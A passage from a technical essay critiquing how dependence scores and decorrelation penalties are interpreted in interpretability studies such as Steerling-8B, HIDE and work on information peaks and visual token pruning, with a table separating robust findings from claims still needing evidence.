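The penalty is 0 when every coordinate of û is uncorrelated with every coordinate of k̂, even if û depends on k̂ nonlinearly. As in the earlier three-point example, one coordinate of û could be −3 for hostile texts, 0 for neutral ones and 3 for friendly ones. That coordinate would show whether a text is "emotional", which is a known concept, but the penalty would not detect this.

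The model can use this hidden copy even though its output layer is linear. Suppose it chooses between "delighted", "furious" and "fine", and û contributes û, −û and 0 to their logits. The two emotional words have a combined probability of 67% when û is 0 and 95% when û is 3 or −3. The unknown part makes emotional words more likely in emotional texts, although its contribution to each logit is uncorrelated with the known concept. Switching off the known concept would not remove this effect.

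The size of the penalty is also hard to interpret. Dividing û by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller without changing any correlation, although a separate reconstruction loss discourages shrinking û. The penalty grows with the number of tokens even when the covariances stay the same. It also doesn't cover the remainder ε, which could carry known concepts too.

Madsen and colleagues report that known and unknown parts separate more cleanly in larger models. One could test whether this also holds for nonlinear dependence by training nonlinear probes to predict known concepts from û and comparing them with probes on the full hidden state. A penalty with characteristic kernels on both parts would target nonlinear dependence directly, as HSIC-based concept erasure does, but such probes would still be needed to check the result.

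### Which conclusions survive

Several of these studies' findings rest on comparisons, interventions or algebra, so they hold whatever the dependence score means:

| Study | Finding that doesn't depend on the score's meaning | Claim that still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HIDE | The method often separates answers marked right and wrong better than perplexity does | Hallucinated answers depend less on the prompt |
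| Information peaks | Banning the peak words lowers accuracy in maths | States at these words carry more information about the answer |
| Sparse Imagination | Half of the tokens are enough for equally successful planning on average | Half of the tokens keep nearly all information about the state |
| Steerling-8B | The contributions to each logit add up exactly | The unknown part contains nothing about known concepts |

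The claim about visual tokens most clearly needs a score with a true maximum, because "nearly all" refers to one. One could choose a few properties of the state, such as the positions of the pile's edges, and estimate η(state | tokens) using the same number of scenes at each drop rate.

The claim about Steerling-8B instead depends on a score of 0 reliably indicating independence, which requires characteristic kernels. For HIDE and the information peaks, the first step is to collect proper pairs. To test the peaks, for example, one could take thousands of problems with yes/no answers and record the state at "Wait" and at an equally common word at a similar point in the reasoning. Estimates of η(answer | state) would show which of the two words has the answer more prominent in its state, even though the population value is 1 for both.
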